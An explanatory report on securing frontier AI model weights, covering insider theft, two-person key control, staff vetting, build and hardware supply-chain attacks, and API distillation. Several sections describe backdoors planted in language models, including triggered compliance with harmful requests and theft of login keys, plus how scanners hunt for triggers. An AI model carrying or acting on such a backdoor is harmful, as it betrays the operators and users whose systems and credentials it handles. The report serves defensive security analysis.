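Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, had legitimate access to confidential information about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. According to the US Department of Justice's 2024 indictment, he copied it into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes to PDF files, and uploaded more than 500 files to a personal cloud account over about a year. While Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was at work. A federal jury convicted Ding of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets in January 2026.

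Model weights can also be stolen through permitted access, although Ding did not take any. In 2023, Meta gave the LLaMA weights to researchers who applied for access, and about a week later somebody posted them online. Neither theft required a flaw in a kernel or hypervisor.

An intruder with an employee's password or login session has the same permissions as the employee. People who work with AI models are attractive targets for the theft of these credentials. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a repository that copied the description of a real OpenAI model almost word for word. On Windows computers, its loading script installed a program that collected data from web browsers, file-transfer settings and cryptocurrency wallets. The repository showed about 244,000 downloads within 18 hours, although the attackers probably inflated the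 number. A developer who ran the script on a work computer could have given the attackers passwords or login sessions for the company's systems.

Physical security keys make stolen passwords much less useful, because the attacker also needs the key. They help less if malware on an employee's computer takes over a session after the employee has logged in.

### Two people for one key

The best defence against a single corrupt or compromised employee is to require two people for every dangerous operation. Thiergart and colleagues call for this "dual authorisation", especially for operations on protected weights and the keys that encrypt them. They want cryptography or an approval system to enforce it, so that one person cannot ignore the rule.

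Secret sharing is one way to do this. Suppose the key is a number *k* between 0 and 16. The company picks a second random number *a* and gives custodian number *x* the share:

*f*(*x*) = *k* + *a* × *x* (mod 17)

With *k* = 5 and *a* = 3, the first three custodians receive 8, 11 and 14. The first two can recover the key as 2 × 8 − 11 = 5, and any other pair can use a similar calculation. A custodian with only one share learns nothing about the key, because for every possible key there is a value of *a* that would have given the first custodian an 8. Real systems use much larger numbers. Custodians should combine their shares only inside an attested enclave, because otherwise the person whose computer combines them gets the whole key.

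A two-person rule works best with few custodians. If each custodian has a 1 per cent chance of being corrupt, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of 50 is corrupt is 39 per cent, and the chance that at least two are is 9 per cent. With ten custodians, these chances fall to 10 per cent and 0.4 per cent. RAND's decision to let as few people as possible into its inference data centre therefore also makes collusion less likely.

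The assumption of independence is optimistic. A state agency that has recruited one custodian will look for a second, and malware that spreads through an office network may reach both approvers' computers. Companies can make collusion harder by changing the pairs regularly. Approvers also need to examine what they approve, which is hard to keep doing if requests arrive all day and almost all are harmless.

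### Five tiers of vetting

The draft SL5 standard assigns every position at the company one of five Sensitivity Levels, SenL-1 to SenL-5, depending on its access to protected models and critical infrastructure. Obligations and checks increase with each level:

| Level | What the employee agrees to | Checks |
|---|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality and monitoring | Background checks; periodic checks of criminal records and accounts |
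| SenL-3 | Also reporting foreign contacts and limits on second jobs | More thorough than SenL-2 |
| SenL-4 | Also dual authorisation and notice of travel | Also interviews with the employee and referees |
| SenL-5 | Also special rules for handling weights and restrictions after leaving the company | Also intensive monitoring of work on the most sensitive systems |

SenL-5 is for the custodians of the weights. At least one of the two people who authorise an operation on the weights must have this level, and only SenL-5 staff may enter Red Zones without an escort. The company repeats the screening every 18 months at SenL-1 and every 13 months at SenL-5, or sooner if monitoring finds something suspicious.

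All employees fill in a "Private SF-86", modelled on the US government's security clearance form. The company can check the answers only against sources that private employers may lawfully use, whereas a government can also consult intelligence files. Thiergart and colleagues call private vetting "inherently limited" and list as an open question whether it is enough for SL5. They suggest that companies might need classified contracts, arrangements to share information with the government, or new laws. Their dual authorisation rule is partly meant to limit the damage if vetting fails.

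Monitoring can also cover behaviour outside the computer system. According to the NIST guidance that the draft reproduces, repeated conflicts with colleagues and signs of resentment often precede some kinds of insider crime, but using personnel records to look for these signs raises privacy concerns. At an AI company, such monitoring could easily flag an employee who keeps objecting to unsafe practices, so whoever investigates should be independent of the managers the employee has criticised.

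### A malicious update with a valid signature

Attestation compares a program's hash with a list of approved hashes, so an attacker who can get a malicious program onto the list does not need to defeat attestation. Developers normally review the source code, then a build server compiles it and a signing service signs the result. An attacker who controls the build server can insert code after the review and before the signing. The enclave's measurement then matches the approved hash, and the key service releases the decryption key to a program that leaks the weights.

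SolarWinds, an American software company, suffered an attack of this kind in 2020. The security company CrowdStrike found that malware on SolarWinds' build server waited for a build of the network management program Orion to begin, replaced one source file with a version that contained a backdoor, and restored the original afterwards. SolarWinds signed the result and distributed it as a normal update. Up to 18,000 customers installed it, including US government agencies. The backdoor was never in SolarWinds' source code archive, so reviewing the code there would not have exposed it.

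Reproducible builds are designed to catch this. A build is reproducible if the same source code and the same tools always produce exactly the same bytes:

build(source, tools) = program

Ordinary builds often fail this test for harmless reasons. For example, a compiler may write the current time into the file, or process source files in whatever order the disk lists them. Once developers have removed these differences, several organisations can build the program on separate machines, and the owner approves its hash only if they all get the same one. In the SolarWinds case, a clean machine elsewhere would have produced a different hash from the infected server.

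But if all the builders use the same compromised compiler, they will all produce the same malicious program. Using different compilers does not solve this directly, because their output differs even when none is compromised. For some processors, seL4's developers instead check that the finished binary matches the source code, so they do not have to rely on the compiler.

Reproducible builds also do not help if the malicious code is in the source. In 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund investigated why remote logins on a Linux computer took half a second longer than usual and found a backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. A contributor using the name Jia Tan had earned the right to publish releases by doing useful work for more than two years. Part of the backdoor was in the published source archive but not in the public development history, so comparing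 the two could have exposed that part. The rest was in the history, disguised as test data.

### Who reviews the enclave's code

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's summary, RAND's requirements for SL4 and SL5 include specifying in advance, auditing and signing the program that runs inside the enclave. The audit must show that the program uses the weights only as far as the AI workload needs and does not leak them.

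Users have a similar interest because, to them, the model's owner is an insider. An owner could approve a program that keeps a copy of every prompt, and attestation would correctly confirm that this program is running. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend letting users audit how their data moves through the program, to check that it does not save or log prompts unnecessarily. Users who cannot do this have to trust the owner as well as the cloud provider.

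The reviewers should not work for the team that wrote the code, and they have to review each new version. A company that updates its inference engine every week has to either review superficially or delay the updates. During a delay, attackers may exploit a known flaw while its fix awaits approval.

### Inspecting chips

Nobody can verify a chip by rebuilding it from source code and comparing hashes, so the draft SL5 standard calls for companies to look for counterfeits, verify where components came from, inspect hardware physically and test a sample of accelerators before accepting a delivery. Suppliers must also pass the security requirements on to their own subcontractors.

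Testing a sample of chips is a good way to find faults that affect every chip, such as a missing security feature, but a poor way to find a few altered ones. If a company tests 300 of 10,000 accelerator chips and 100 of the 10,000 have been altered, the sample has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip. If only five have been altered, the chance is about 14 per cent. Inspectors must also recognise the alteration when they test an affected chip. A spy who wants to steal weights may need only one altered chip, so the company should also protect deliveries in transit and buy from several suppliers where the market allows it.

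### Backdoors in the weights

A signature on a model file shows who published it and whether anyone has changed it since, but not how the model will behave. Help Net Security reports that Microsoft and Nvidia treat an unsigned model as an unresolved risk and warn that "no volume of behavioral testing establishes what an artifact is, only how it behaves." A careful operator therefore needs signatures to verify a model's origin and integrity, and tests to assess its behaviour.

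ProjectDiscovery spent less than $50 on the backdoored version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct described at the start of this report, according to slabb in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*. The researchers trained about 43 million parameters, or 0.6 per cent of the model. The backdoor was concentrated in the later layers, but undoing the changes to those layers reduced its success rate only from 100 to 77 per cent, so an operator could not have repaired the model that way. The altered model sent out private login keys as well as the project's stored passwords.

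Microsoft researchers planted backdoors with even smaller changes, editing as few as six neurons, the basic units of a neural network, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026). The backdoors caused AI agents to execute commands. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn in *Trained to betray* that attackers can also poison the datasets developers use for further training, so that developers create the backdoor without knowing it.

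In *BadEngram*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) put a backdoor into a part of the model that a security check could easily overlook. Some new models look up short word sequences in a large table of learned values, and a "gate" controls how strongly each value influences the rest of the calculation. The table can be kept in the host's ordinary memory, apart from the other weights, because the model needs only a few entries at a time.

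They tested the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters. They changed 0.019 per cent of the parameters, all in the part that connects the table to the rest of the model. The goal was to make the model comply with harmful requests whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. The table shows how often it did so on two standard sets of harmful requests, with a separate altered model for each set:

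| Model and prompt | HarmBench (115 requests) | AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Without the trigger, the altered model complied with one HarmBench request and the original with two, so an ordinary safety test would not have raised suspicion. On 100 harmless factual questions, the altered model got 84 right and the original 87, a difference that could easily be chance. The attack failed about half the time on HarmBench, but an attacker who knows the trigger can try again.

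Fogel and colleagues also ran experiments on a very small model, where they could switch off individual steps. The trigger worked 96.6 per cent of the time, but only 0.32 per cent of the time when they closed the gates while the model processed the trigger. This confirmed that the backdoor acted through the memory. They did not repeat these experiments on the large model.

A signature prevents this attack only if it covers every part of the model. The changes to Qwen left the lookup table untouched, so checking the table alone would have missed them. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that compares all of a model's files with a list signed by the publisher. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. They note that it cannot detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it.

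### Looking for an unknown trigger

If the signature is valid but the buyer does not fully trust the developer, someone has to search the model for a backdoor. Trying every possible trigger is infeasible. A vocabulary of 131,072 tokens allows 2<sup>51</sup>, or about 2 quadrillion, triggers of just three tokens. Testing them all at a thousand per second would take more than 70,000 years.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a more practical scanner. It relies on three observations, which The Hacker News' *Microsoft Develops Scanner to Detect Backdoors in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) describes:

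- Backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to plant the backdoor, including the trigger, and can be made to repeat them.
- When the trigger appears, the model focuses on it to an unusual degree, and its output becomes much less random.
- An incomplete or slightly wrong version of the trigger often works too.

The scanner gets the model to reproduce memorised text, then tests pieces of that text for the other signs and returns a ranked list of possible triggers. Its users don't need to know the trigger or what the backdoor does. They do need the model's files, so customers can't scan a model they can reach only through an API. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same output. ProjectDiscovery's backdoor, which always made the same kind of request, is probably easier for it to find than BadEngram, which makes the model comply with many different requests.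 Microsoft warns that the scanner cannot find every kind of backdoor.

Operators should therefore also limit what a backdoored model can do. ProjectDiscovery's model could steal passwords only because the coding tool let it both read them and connect to the internet. Limiting permissions does not help when the harm is in the text itself, as with instructions for a weapon or subtly wrong research.

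### Copying a model through its replies

Distillation means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it all the time to make smaller and cheaper versions of their own models. A competitor can do the same through an API:

1. It writes a large number of prompts that cover the abilities it wants, such as programming or mathematics.
2. It sends them to the teacher and stores the replies.
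3. It discards bad replies, for instance programs that fail their tests.
4. It trains its own model to produce the remaining replies when given the same prompts.

For each token *y* in the teacher's reply, training reduces the student's loss:

loss = −log<sub>2</sub> *p*(*y*)

Here *p*(*y*) is the probability the student assigns to that token. At a probability of 25 per cent, the loss is 2 bits. When training raises the probability to 50 per cent, the loss falls to 1 bit. Over millions of replies, the student learns to solve problems in much the same way as the teacher.

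Distillation can save a competitor much of the work of developing the teacher model's abilities, but it is not equivalent to stealing the weights. The student's weights are different from the teacher's, and the competitor still needs a capable model to start with and enough computing power to train it.

None of the isolation mechanisms in earlier sections prevents copying a model through the API, because the user receives only replies that they are entitled to. A cap on outbound data does little to stop it either. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. If an average reply had 1,000 tokens of 17 bits each, the replies would total about 34 gigabytes, or about 3 per cent of a terabyte of weights. A large public service has to send out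 far more than that anyway.

Rate limits on individual accounts don't help much when the exchanges are spread across so many accounts. Sixteen million exchanges across 24,000 accounts is fewer than 700 each, or about 22 a day if spread over a month, and many programmers exceed that in their normal work. Providers do better by checking customers' identities and looking for groups of accounts that share payment details or send similar prompts. Competitors can respond by buying access through resellers, and stricter checks inconvenience honest customers.

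Providers can also hide the model's reasoning and return only the final answer. The draft SL5 standard suggests this to save bandwidth, and it also gives competitors less to learn from. The draft's air gap prevents outsiders from using the most sensitive models at all. This is a much more reliable defence than any account check, but the provider gives up the income from selling access to those models.

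### Accusations against Chinese companies

The US government and Anthropic have both accused Chinese AI companies of distilling American models. Distillation is a standard technique and is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict using their models' outputs to build competing models. Using false accounts to get around those terms would be different from distilling one's own model.

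It is unclear how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. To find out, somebody would have to train the same model with and without the American models' outputs and compare the results. The number of messages a company collected reflects its effort but doesn't measure how much its model improved.

If distillation explains most of that progress, American companies could slow their Chinese competitors considerably by controlling access to their APIs. But even perfect account checks would make little difference if those competitors rely mostly on their own research.

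The US government is also considering trade restrictions. Uren (2026) wrote in July, in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, that to protect investment in American frontier models, the Trump administration seemed certain to put some Chinese technology companies on the Entity List, which restricts exports to listed companies. Listing could make it harder for a company to buy American technology for training its next model, but the company would keep the replies it has already collected.
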